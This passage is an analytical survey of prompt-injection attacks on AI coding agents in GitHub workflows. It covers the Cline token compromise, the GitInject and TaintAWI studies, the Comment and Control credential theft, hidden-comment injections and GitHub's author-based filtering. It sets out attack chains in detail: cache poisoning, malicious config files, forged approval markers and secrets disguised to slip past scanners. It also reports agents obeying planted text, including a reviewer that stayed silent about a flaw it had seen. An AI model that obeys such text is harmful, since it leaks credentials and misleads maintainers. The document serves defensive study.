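A build pipeline is the set of automated jobs that test, package and publish a program. An AI agent in a pipeline may run in the same system as the credentials for publishing releases, so a stranger who influences the agent can sometimes affect everyone who installs the software. In February 2026, an intruder published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. For seven weeks before that, Cline had run an agent that read issues from any GitHub account and could execute commands.

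On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues and wrote a first reply. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that anyone could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that the issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt. The security company Aikido had published a warning about this kind of setup, under the name PromptPwnd, 17 days before the maintainers added the workflow.

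Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He tried to reach Cline three more times without success, then published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow the same day and replaced its publishing credentials. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered that it had replaced them all. But Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and the exposed token still worked.

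On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, the intruder used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's advisory, reproduced in GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was that installing Cline now also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. Based on the time given in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later. Cline didn't publish a clean version until 11:23 a.m.

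The grith.ai blog post refers to approximately 4,000 downloads, but its widely repeated headline, relayed in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), gives the figure as machines. No one has counted the machines, and one machine can download a package several times. The download figure is plausible, since the AI Incident Database quotes an estimate of 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours.

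Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) stresses that the release contained no malicious code. The intruder chose not to include any, but could have used the same token to publish a program that stole users' passwords.

### From the triage job to the publishing tokens

The triage job didn't look dangerous. Cline had restricted its GitHub token, and the only other secret it held was the key for Cline's Anthropic account. The weak point was the cache in which GitHub Actions keeps downloaded components so that jobs don't have to fetch them every time. Any job running on a project's main branch can write to this cache, even if nobody configured it to use caching. Khan describes the route in four stages:

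1. An issue title persuades Claude to install a software package. Packages can run code during installation, so the outsider's code runs inside the triage job without Claude ever reading it.
2. That code puts altered components into the shared cache.
3. The job that publishes a test version of Cline every night loads those components, and the code hidden in them copies the publishing tokens.
4. The tokens also work for ordinary releases, because the registries tie a token to a publisher or a package, and Cline used the same ones for both kinds of release.

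Khan tried the first stage on his own copy of the project, where Claude Opus 4.5 complied every time.

Removing the shell, the tool that let Claude run commands, would have stopped this attack at the first stage. Claude could still have read issues and suggested labels, which is most of what triage involves. Khan recommends removing the tools for writing and editing files as well. Cline could instead have prevented strangers' issues from triggering the job, but that would have left the agent little to triage.

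The case also shows that the strict rule from the first section is hard to apply by looking at tokens alone. The triage job's token was fairly weak, but the job could influence a much more powerful job through the cache. To enforce the rule, GitHub would have to mark everything the triage job put in the cache as coming from an outsider, and refuse to publish a release built from it. Khan's simpler advice is that jobs with publishing credentials should not use a cache at all. Cline has since made that change, which makes its releases slightly slower.

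### What is known about the intruder

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had found. That is probably right, but part of the attack route is inferred.

Cline has confirmed that the intruder used the npm token that Cline had failed to revoke. There is also good evidence that somebody attacked the triage job before Khan's findings were public. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January with a hostile title that closely matched Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests on a copy of Cline's project that was public at the time. The account kept opening and closing test issues until 31 January. Khan reports that Cline's nightly release jobs began failing that day in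 a way that suggests a tampered cache.

No available record connects this account to the token or to the release almost three weeks later. Bargury could not recover the deleted files, so the attacker's program cannot be examined. He still attributes the release to the account with "high confidence". Khan is more cautious. Before the release he called the triage job the most obvious way in, and afterwards he wrote only that the same person was presumably responsible.

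Bargury suspects the account belonged to a bug hunter making a point, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the account had just probed a test project that the company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Cline had known, or could have known, about the flaw for almost four weeks when the hostile issue appeared.

### How many projects have the same weakness

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, searched for similar weaknesses across public projects. Teams build GitHub workflows from reusable components called actions. Of the 1,033 supposedly AI-assisted actions that the researchers examined, 453 accepted a prompt, but only 21 let a project control who could start them. (Another 301 turned out not to use a language model at all.)

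The researchers then built TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files without running them and traces where outsiders' text can go. It looks for two patterns, and a workflow that labelled new issues in OpenAI's Codex project contained both. One job put the issue's title and body in a prompt and asked the Codex agent to choose labels. A second job, an ordinary script, applied the labels the agent returned.

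In the first pattern, text to agent, an outsider's words reach an agent and may change how it uses its tools. In the second, agent output to script, the words influence a model's answer, and a script then acts on it. This can happen even if the model has no tools. The stranger in the upload bug thread has no permission to label issues, but could get the script to apply a label by influencing the model's choice. If the script accepted only labels from a fixed list, the damage would be limited to a wrong label.

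TaintAWI assumes, much as the strict rule does, that an outsider whose text is in the prompt can influence everything the model writes. It counts only defenses that software enforces, such as a list of permitted users, so telling the model to ignore planted instructions does not count.

Among 13,392 workflows, TaintAWI found 881 with a path from an outsider's text to a prompt or script. Guards blocked the path in 362 of these. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, just under 4% of all the workflows, spread over 440 projects. The second pattern appeared in 419 of the exploitable workflows and the first in 103, including 26 with both.

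The results differ greatly between actions. The shares below come from dividing each action's confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use it.

| Action | Built-in control over who starts it | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action | no | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
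| Gemini CLI Action | no | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's AI Inference | no | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

These figures suggest that a built-in control helps a lot, especially since only 56 of the 881 workflows had a working check of their own. But the actions also do different jobs. AI Inference only returns text, so projects often pass its answers to a script, which produces the second pattern. Copying may also have raised its total, since seven of the 26 cases that maintainers responded to involved a workflow file with the same name, summary.yml.

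### What reading the files can't show

"Exploitable" here means that a person checked the path and found it open, whether or not anyone had attacked the workflow or the model would have followed an attacker's instructions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a workflow may lack a secret it needs or fail whenever it runs. The total is also a poor measure of severity, because a case where a stranger can choose an issue's label counts the same as one where a stranger can run commands. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the reported cases by the time of writing, which gives the findings some outside confirmation.

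The count is probably too low for another reason. TaintAWI lists titles, bodies, comments and similar fields as sources of danger, so it would probably miss a workflow that puts only the issue's number in the prompt and lets the agent fetch the text through a restricted command. Wang and colleagues describe this design as safer, but the agent still reads the outsider's words. Anthropic's own triage workflow passed only the issue number, and RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, hijacked it anyway. The low share for Claude Code Action may therefore partly reflect how its users write their prompts.

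None of these numbers shows how often outsiders actually plant instructions, the subject of *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026).

### Checking who starts the agent

By default, Claude Code Action runs only for people who can change the project's code. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found that this check also admitted every GitHub App, a type of automated account, on the assumption that an administrator had installed it. But anyone can register an app and have it open an issue on a public project. Anthropic used the action on the project containing its own source code, so an attacker could have altered a component that thousands of other projects load. Anthropic fixed the flaw four days after RyotaK reported it in January 2026.

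Projects can also turn the check off. Anthropic's documentation called this risky, but its example workflow for issue triage disabled it too, with a note that triage needed this to handle issues from people without write access. Many projects inherited the problem from the example, and Cline's workflow had the same setting.

Even a check that works correctly only establishes who started the agent, and the agent also reads text written by other people. RyotaK showed that an attacker who had obtained a token from a triage job could edit a trusted person's issue after that person had started the agent but before the agent read it. In response, Anthropic made the action ignore text edited after the run begins.

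Even that left an opening, according to CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*. A triage user can label issues but not change code, much like the past contributor in the upload bug thread. The action checked the permissions of the account that triggered the run and filtered out later comments, and CodeAnt AI writes that both controls "looked correct in isolation".

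Tenable (2026) found another way past the check, using a file instead of a comment. When a maintainer asked Claude to look at a pull request, the action loaded a configuration file from the outsider's version of the project and ran whatever program the file named. Anthropic has fixed this too.

### GitInject: attacks on live pipelines

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found that configuration files were the most serious weakness in its tests. Coding agents look for files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where a project's owners describe their conventions, and treat them as the owners' instructions. When an agent reviews an outsider's pull request, the job often loads the outsider's version of the project, including any such file the outsider has added, so the agent reads that text as if the owners had written it.

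GitInject runs attacks on real GitHub workflows. For each run, it creates a temporary repository, submits the hostile pull request or issue, lets the workflow respond, checks what happened and deletes the repository. It checks for outcomes such as a leaked token by inspecting the repository directly. A model judged whether a review had missed a planted flaw, and the researchers checked each verdict.

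The team tried eleven attacks on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, aiming to steal credentials, list private repositories, corrupt a review or run up the owner's bill. Of the 23 applicable combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded, and each provider had at least one serious failure.

The results depended on the model and on where the outsider put the text. Excluding the attacks on the owner's bill, six of nine models resisted every attack placed in the description of a pull request or issue. Seven of the nine failed when the instructions were in a configuration file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never attempted the forbidden action in Mellafe Zuvic's test, failed both configuration-file attacks.

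In one of these attacks, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw. It also added a configuration file with a note that another team would check that kind of code. Claude did not report the flaw in its review, although it had noticed the flaw when the file was absent. The attack required neither a secret nor a shell, and the agent did only what a reviewer is allowed to do. The harm comes if a maintainer relies on the review and merges the code. Microsoft (2026) describes a bot that outsiders could use to propose a harmful change. Planted text led the bot to add a hidden script to a documentation page, and the script would have stolen readers' login tokens if anyone had merged it.

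GitInject ran each attack five times and got the same result every time on GitHub, but five failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 43%. The wording of an attack also matters. Khan's harmless-looking request to install a package worked on Claude Opus 4.5 when placed in an issue title, whereas the Claude models in GitInject refused to hand over credentials when an issue title told them to. GitInject also changed the trigger in Google's workflow so that outsiders' pull requests could reach secrets. GitHub normally withholds secrets from these pull requests, though some projects make the same change to get automatic reviews.

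Live testing caught attacks that simulations missed. The researchers ran 69 possible attacks, 14 of which worked on GitHub, through three established test suites that simulate an agent's tools. The best of the three, AgentDojo, missed 10 of the 14, and the other two missed them all. One reason is that GitHub's standard step for loading a project's code saves a working token in a file, and the simulated tools had no such file to read. The suites' designers didn't have build pipelines in mind, so these misses don't show that the suites are poor for other uses.

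Simulation can also raise false alarms. One attack, which would have attached a release's version number to unreviewed code, worked in all five attempts from the owner's account. The workflow never started from an outsider's account, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow needs.

### Comment and Control: how three vendors responded

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University published Comment and Control, a set of attacks that stole credentials from Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Each attack began with text in a pull request or issue and sent the stolen credentials back through GitHub. The first two agents could start automatically, but Copilot needed a person to assign it the issue.

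All three vendors confirmed the findings, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports, but their repairs were modest:

- Anthropic rated its flaw critical, paid $100 and blocked the one command that Guan had used. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle with different text.
- Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the model's instructions, leaving its tools unchanged.
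- GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of its architecture.

GitHub's agent had the most protection. According to Guan's own account in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), GitHub had removed secrets from the agent's command environment, scanned its changes for credentials and limited its network connections. Guan found the secrets in a neighbouring process and disguised them so the scanner didn't recognise them. The agent then published them in a pull request, which the network limits had to allow because the agent's job is to propose changes.

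Anthropic told Guan that its security review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is a fair warning to customers, but an odd limitation for a security tool. Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and refusing everything else, which would have helped Cline too. If commands are blocked one at a time, an attacker can look for another that does the same thing.

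### What each defence stops and costs

Isbarov and colleagues tested several such restrictions against nine attacks delivered through pull requests, and checked whether the agents could still complete five ordinary review tasks.

| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the GitHub token to a file | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
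| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All three of these | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

The first defence has no drawbacks, so every project should adopt it, whether or not it uses an AI agent. Restricting the agent's tools stopped credential theft in the test, but it didn't prevent a review from overlooking a flaw, because the agent doesn't need a tool to leave something out. Removing Markdown files, the format of the configuration files tested, stopped the attacks that relied on them, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing documentation. Agents also accept instructions in a growing number of other file types, so a project that blocks files by type has to check every new release of the agent for additions.

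The trusted-authors setting scored perfectly because every attack in the test came from someone outside the trusted list. A company whose employees write nearly all the code may accept losing one task in five under that setting, but an open-source project that gets most of its changes from strangers would lose most of its automatic reviews.

The last row is a reason for caution about relying on separate write jobs, which GitHub's Agentic Workflows use. Removing the agent's permission to merge prevents it from accepting a bad change by itself, but all nine attacks still achieved their original aim.

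## How common hidden instructions to AI agents are on GitHub

In November 2026, Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware published *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, the first large count of hidden text aimed at AI agents on GitHub. They searched about 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments and found such text in 2,281 of them, or 16 per million. Only 43 were attacks. Two thirds were notes from a project to its own agents, in a form that an outsider could copy.

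### Searching for text that people can't see

About 95 million of the items are all the public issues and pull requests created on GitHub from June to September 2026, without their comments. The rest of the data comes from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and includes comments going back to August 2025. The archive is patchy. In August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues that Nakibly and Babo collected themselves. They also searched the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million most-starred repositories.

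A keyword search produced mostly false matches. The researchers searched one month of data for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false. Of the false matches, 53 were ordinary English, 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of filters and injection detectors. Google had the same problem when it searched the open web, where most matches were educational material. Keyword searches also miss attacks that are worded differently or written in other languages.

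The researchers therefore looked for hidden text. Their program extracts HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub never displays HTML comments, but most agents receive them with the rest of the raw text. Few of the extracted comments have anything to do with AI, so the researchers narrowed them down in several more steps.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Find hidden text and discard routine markers from GitHub apps | 4,902,477 |
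| A fast model flags possible instructions to an AI | 34,448 |
| A stronger model checks the flagged items | 13,141 |
| Discard text that came from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| People review every remaining item | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the models had kept. Many projects provide a template for new issues or pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments. GitHub copies the template into each new issue or pull request, so the guidance appears under the name of whoever filed it. Filtering text by author has the same problem, because the person who posted a sentence may not have written it.

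Manual reviewers confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 remaining items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks. They found the other 11 attacks among items that the model had put in a milder category. If a filter had blocked every item the model labelled as an attack, 97% of the blocked items would not have been attacks, although the model was given only the title, the repository's name and the hidden text.

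Review can't catch attacks that the models missed. The screening model, GPT-5.6 Luna, later obeyed some of the attacks in a separate test, so a hidden instruction might also have misled it during screening. The researchers tried to prevent this by marking the hidden text as data and telling the model never to follow it.

### Defining an attack by its victim

A maintainer who configures the project's own triage agent to skip an issue may use nearly the same words as an outsider who attacks the project by telling that agent to skip a security check. Nakibly and Babo therefore count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party, whoever wrote it.

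Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue that the maintainers' agents read, while maintainers write READMEs that visitors' agents read. In one README, a project's lead developer hid an encoded instruction for visitors' agents to buy a digital token. The developer was allowed to edit the file but, as an outsider in the visitor's session, had no right to spend the visitor's money.

The count excludes owners testing their own agents and declared security tests that can do no harm. It includes probes that send data to an outside collection service, because such a service can receive real secrets. Six of the 43 attacks did this, so some of the attackers may be researchers or bug hunters. Most of the attackers were not using throwaway accounts. Among the accounts that still existed, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years.

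| Use of hidden text | Findings | Repositories | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 43 | 32 | Steal the agent's secrets |
| Defensive text | 345 | 96 | Keep contributors' agents out of the part a person must fill in |
| Content override | 374 | 156 | Set the language, tone or format of a team's AI reviewer |
| First-party orchestration | 1,519 | 178 | Let a project's agents coordinate with each other |

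The defensive text is mostly polite. OpenHands, for example, asks agents not to edit the section of a pull request where a person vouches for the testing. Only 4% of the defensive findings in the four-month collection were traps, such as a request to add robot emojis to the title. The content override category includes 43 requests for reviews in Japanese, but about 11% of the category consists of plans for the AI that the author hid from human reviewers. One, in a project called pandas-stubs, is headed "invisible to human reviewers". The plan is harmless, but the AI reviewing that pull request sees text that the human reviewer doesn't.

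Hidden instructions were much less common in READMEs. Of the two million repositories, 107 had READMEs with hidden text for AI agents, and four had attacks. These were two distinct attacks, each found in a repository and its renamed copy. A further search of 250,000 newly created repositories found no attacks.

### What the attackers wanted

Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests, usually placed after a believable bug report or small correction. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project runs, most often the one that sorts new issues. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which appear only in a project's workflow files, so those attackers had studied their target.

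Nineteen attacks were attempts to steal secrets. In one, someone reported a crash in Google's Gemini CLI project involving unusual characters in a key. In hidden text, they instructed the agent that checks for duplicate issues to disguise the workflow's token and copy it somewhere a later step might reveal it.

Another 16 tried to use the agent for the attacker's own benefit. Eleven were copies of the same bait issue, which one account posted in eleven of its own repositories to make other people's agents star its projects. Another attacker requested a new command for a small game bot whose owner lets a coding agent build what users ask for. The hidden part of the request would have made the command give the attacker a million points each time it ran.

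The last eight tried to forge the agent's verdict. In Microsoft's agent-framework project, a fake internal note claimed someone had already reviewed the issue and told the agent to output the values its gate accepts.

These attacks tend to stay online. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still there with their hidden text intact. The bait account had removed seven of its own, and only one of the targeted projects had deleted an attack. Other projects had closed the issue, which leaves the text in place for any agent that later reads it.

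### Approvals that anyone can type

Nakibly and Babo had not expected to find projects coordinating their own agents this way. They counted a case only if they could show that the project had written the hidden marker and that an AI model or its supporting software reads it. In a project called aidevops, several agents share one list of issues. To take an issue, an agent posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the first claim gets the issue. In other projects, a script reads a hidden marker to decide which agent gets an issue, or a maintainer leaves the AI reviewer an instruction about its report.

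The researchers found that 47 of these markers, in ten projects, signal permission by recording an approval, a change that is ready to merge or a bypassed check. One tool wrote 28 of them. GitHub checks an account's permissions when the account applies a label or merges a change, but it doesn't check whether a comment's author has the authority the comment claims. In the upload bug thread, the stranger can't approve a fix but could post a comment that records an approval in the project's exact format. If the software that reads the marker checks only the text, it will treat the fix as approved.

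The researchers did not examine whether the software that reads these comments checks who posted them, so it is unknown how many projects would accept a forged comment. GitHub records who posted each comment, so the check is easy to write. The researchers saw no attack that copied a project's real marker. The closest was the fake note in agent-framework, whose author had invented the format. Most of the projects are tiny, with a median of one star, so a forged approval would usually affect few people.

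The practice is spreading quickly, however. Between June and September 2026, the rate rose from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects in that collection rose from 11 to 69. The real volume must be much larger, because almost half of the markers were in comments, which only the incomplete archive covers.

Nakibly and Babo advise projects to accept markers only from their own bots and trusted accounts, and preferably to replace any marker that grants permission with a signal only maintainers can set, such as a label. The stranger in the upload bug thread could not apply a label, but the past contributor could, so a label would not show that the maintainer had approved.

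Checking the author also fails if an outsider can get the project's own agent to post the marker, as in Cato's imagined attack on Jira. One of the 43 attacks tried something similar. The attacker hid text in a pull request to Google's adk-python project to get the triage agent to post a comment saying that the project's bot had verified the change.

### Replaying the attacks against five models

To see whether the attacks could work, the researchers tested all 43 on five models outside GitHub. Each model had a short system prompt suited to the agent the attacker had targeted, and imitation tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools recorded the model's requests without carrying them out. Each model answered once with the hidden text and once without it. The researchers counted a model as complying only if it followed at least part of the hidden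 instruction and did not take the same action without the hidden text.

| Model | Complied | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with hidden text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with 19% of the attacks. It followed four of the eight that forged a verdict and four of the 19 that sought secrets. It ignored all 11 copies of the bait issue, and excluding those, it complied with 25%. Seven of its eight failures involved triage agents. This is a problem for maintainers because triage agents run on every new issue, so a project is most likely to use a small model there to save money.

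The zeros don't rule out occasional compliance. The test collected only one response per attack, so a model that complied once in fifty times could easily have scored zero, and it judged attacks with several steps only on the first step. An agent that refuses to answer also fails to do its job. If an assistant refused to respond to a whole thread, one hostile comment could stop it from helping the maintainer with a genuine bug.

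### Stripping hidden text

When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model complied. Their method almost guaranteed this result, because every attack was in an HTML comment and they disregarded anything a model also did without the comment. Stripping comments is still a useful defence against attacks like these, because a few lines of ordinary code can do it without interpreting the text.

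GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes code for issues that people assign to it. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists HTML comments among the hidden content that GitHub removes before user input reaches the agent. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent also responds only to people with write access. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) points out that there are other ways to hide text in an issue, and an attacker can always write instructions in plain view.

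Stripping hidden text also deletes its friendly uses, which outnumber attacks by about 50 to one. Agents that coordinate through HTML comments would no longer see each other's claims, and a team would lose its reviewer settings. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing only hidden text that outsiders wrote. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter by author that also covers visible text. However, some templates contain instructions for the project's own AI, and a simple filter by author would remove these once GitHub has copied them into an outsider's pull request.

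### What one attack in 3.3 million items means

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items, but that average is a poor guide to the risk to any one project, because many of those items belong to projects with no agent to attack. Gemini CLI, which has a well-known triage agent, received four attacks between March and August 2026. A prominent project with such an agent should expect hidden attacks every year.

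The count also leaves out every attack in visible text, such as the hostile issue title in the Cline case or an issue like the one in GitLost. The search did not cover commit messages, code, agents' configuration files or private repositories. The count may also miss attackers' trial runs, because the researchers' rules exclude tests that people run on their own repositories. Microsoft believes that the attack on a documentation bot described in the previous section was a trial run on a copy of a large project.

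The figure also does not show how many attacks succeeded on GitHub. A single success can do a lot of damage, as the unauthorised Cline release showed.

### Comparison with the open web

Nakibly and Babo consider their overall rate comparable to the open web's, which they put at roughly 13 injections per million pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and reports 15,387 injections, but 3,312 of those came from targeted searches of two other services. Without them, the rate is about 10 per million. The web study relied on keywords, so its rate and Nakibly and Babo's don't measure quite the same thing.

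GitHub and the general web differ more in who writes the injections and why than in how common they are. In the general web crawl, site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections, while users posting comments wrote 1.8%. Many operators wanted to disrupt or turn away programs that collect their pages. Of the 15,387 injections in the crawl, 13 (under 0.1%) tried to extract secrets or a system prompt, compared with 19 of GitHub's 2,281 (0.8%). A likely reason is that an agent on GitHub often holds a token worth stealing, while a program that collects web pages may hold nothing of value. Google also found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to deter AI agents in its own search of the web, although its detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

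Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the web injections on 13 models by asking for a summary of each page. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when the page arrived as plain text, and 1.1% when it arrived with its HTML. Converting the page to plain text kept the hidden words but removed the markup that showed they were hidden. Part of the difference arose because the HTML versions were longer and often exceeded a model's input limit, so the model produced no usable answer. Even so, software that prepares text for an agent should delete the hidden words along with the markup, because removing only the markup makes them look like visible text.

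## GitHub Agentic Workflows: filtering text by its author and holding back writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product that Noma attacked in GitLost, can withhold from the agent everything that untrusted people wrote, including visible instructions that deleting hidden text would leave in place. By default, the agent can only propose changes, which a separate job then checks and makes.

### Lockdown mode

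GitHub's first filter by author was lockdown mode, which it added to its MCP server in December 2025. In public repositories, this mode limits the assistant to text from people with push access (permission to change the code). DevClass had found this idea crude after Invariant Labs' demonstration.

In lockdown mode, an assistant that requests a single issue or pull request by an outsider gets an error, and one that requests the comments on an issue gets a list without the outsiders' comments. The announcement doesn't mention the tool that lists a repository's issues, so it is unclear whether lockdown mode would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, in which the developer asked about all the issues. The same release also made the server remove invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in code blocks by default.

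In the upload bug thread, that leaves only the maintainer's comment. The assistant would learn that the fix must keep the old configuration format, but not what needs fixing.

The server needs someone's credentials to check with GitHub whether an author has push access. A server with many users caches the results to save time. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a flaw in which the cache also kept the first user's credentials, which the server then used for everyone else. Suppose Ana connected first and Ben second. The server checked authors in Ben's repositories based on what Ana could see, so it could treat an outsider's text as trusted and pass it to Ben's assistant. If Ana's credentials expired, every check failed for every user until someone restarted the server.

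The advisory rates the flaw 6 out of 10. It affected only servers accessed over HTTP with lockdown mode on, but that is the setup intended for serving many users. Like Hardy's compiler, the server held authority from more than one source and used authority from the wrong one.

Lockdown mode may also block text from trusted contributors when the user has no role in the repository. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes an August 2026 test of this case on a public repository. The server refused to show an outsider's issue, as intended, but it also refused one by somebody who probably had push access. The error message suggests that the tester's credentials weren't allowed to look up other people's permissions. Lockdown mode therefore suits people who help run a project, because an assistant used by anyone else may get nothing to read.

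GitHub lists triage, planning and spam detection among the jobs for which a team can reasonably turn lockdown mode off. These jobs all involve reading what strangers write. Lockdown mode can only be on or off, so it leaves them with no protection, and GitHub developed a second filter with several settings.

### Five levels of trust

The newer filter, integrity filtering, gives every issue, comment, pull request and commit one of five levels. In a public repository, according to GitHub, they work as follows:

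| Level | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits in the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Text by owners, members of the organisation and collaborators; pull requests from branches inside the repository; trusted bots |
| Unapproved | Text by contributors who have no role in the project, including first-time contributors |
| None | Text by everyone else |
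| Blocked | Text by accounts that the team has blocked |

The person who writes a workflow chooses a minimum level. A gateway between the agent and GitHub checks every item a tool call returns, removes those below the minimum and logs each removal. The model never receives the removed items, so it makes no difference how persuasive they are.

If nobody chooses a level, the minimum in a public repository is `approved`. This default is sensible because it protects even teams that don't know about prompt injection. Private repositories have no filter unless someone sets one up.

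The approved level admits more people than lockdown mode's test. GitHub counts anyone invited to work on a repository as a collaborator, even if they are only allowed to label and close issues. The past contributor in the upload bug thread would therefore pass this filter but not lockdown mode.

Teams can also change the level of particular items. Combining the rules on GitHub's reference page with those that GitHub Next gives for emoji reactions, the gateway works out a level in this order:

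1. It starts from the author's relationship to the project, whether anyone has merged the item, and whether the repository is private.
2. If the author is on the workflow's list of trusted users, it raises the item to approved.
3. If the item has an approval label, it raises the item to approved.
4. If an owner, member or collaborator has reacted with a thumbs-up or a heart, it raises the item to approved. Teams have to turn this feature on.
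5. If such a person has reacted with a thumbs-down or a confused face, or if the item has a refusal label, it lowers the item to none, whatever the earlier steps did.
6. If the author is on the block list, it removes the item, and nothing can restore it.

Steps 3 and 4 are forms of endorsement. Only the block list hides text from every workflow. A workflow whose minimum is `none` can still read an item that someone has labeled as refused, according to a test in GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*.

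### Six items under two settings

Suppose the project with the upload bug has two workflows that look up six items. One has its minimum set to `approved` and the other to `unapproved`.

| Item | Level | Minimum approved | Minimum unapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's bug report | None | Hidden | Hidden |
| A comment by someone who once had a spelling correction merged | Unapproved | Hidden | Visible |
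| The past contributor's guess | Approved | Visible | Visible |
| The maintainer's comment | Approved | Visible | Visible |
| A second stranger's report, to which the maintainer has added an approval label | Approved | Visible | Visible |
| A commit by a third stranger, which the maintainer merged last year | Merged | Visible | Visible |

Changing the setting affects only one of the six items. The original bug report stays hidden under both settings because its author has no history with the project. The maintainer would have to read and approve it before either workflow could use it.

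This is awkward for triage, where GitHub recommends a minimum of `unapproved`. GitHub's *Example* of automated maintenance is built around a triage workflow, Repo Assist, which the guide says sees all incoming content, including from untrusted users, so that nothing is silently ignored. But the guide also sets Repo Assist's minimum to `unapproved`, which hides issues by people like the stranger. Both can be true only if a new issue reaches the model without passing through the filter.

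### The text that starts the workflow

Text can take such a route when an event starts a workflow, because an activation step can pass the event's title, body or comment directly to the agent. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how this step cleans the text. The step disables mentions of other users, converts HTML tags into parentheses, removes links to untrusted domains, strips control characters and cuts off very long text. The document does not describe any check of the author's level. One of its diagrams labels the result "Safe for AI consumption", which is too optimistic, because a request in plain English passes through all of these steps unchanged.

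The filter does apply when the agent has to fetch the issue with a tool. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 562,877 archives of logs from Agentic Workflows. In one of its examples, an agent was supposed to triage an issue in the OpenFeature project. The gateway blocked access to the issue because of the integrity policy, and the agent reported that it couldn't do the job.

Whether the filter covers the triggering text depends on how the team wrote the workflow. Scheduled workflows are easier to protect because they have no triggering text and must fetch every issue through a tool. Scheduled runs account for 45% of the logs in GH-AWTrace. About 40% come from runs started by issues, pull requests, comments or discussions, which strangers can often create in a public repository.

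The configuration that Levi published for GitLost took the filter's minimum level from a variable filled in at run time, so the file does not show which level applied. The filter would have stopped the leak if all of the following were true:

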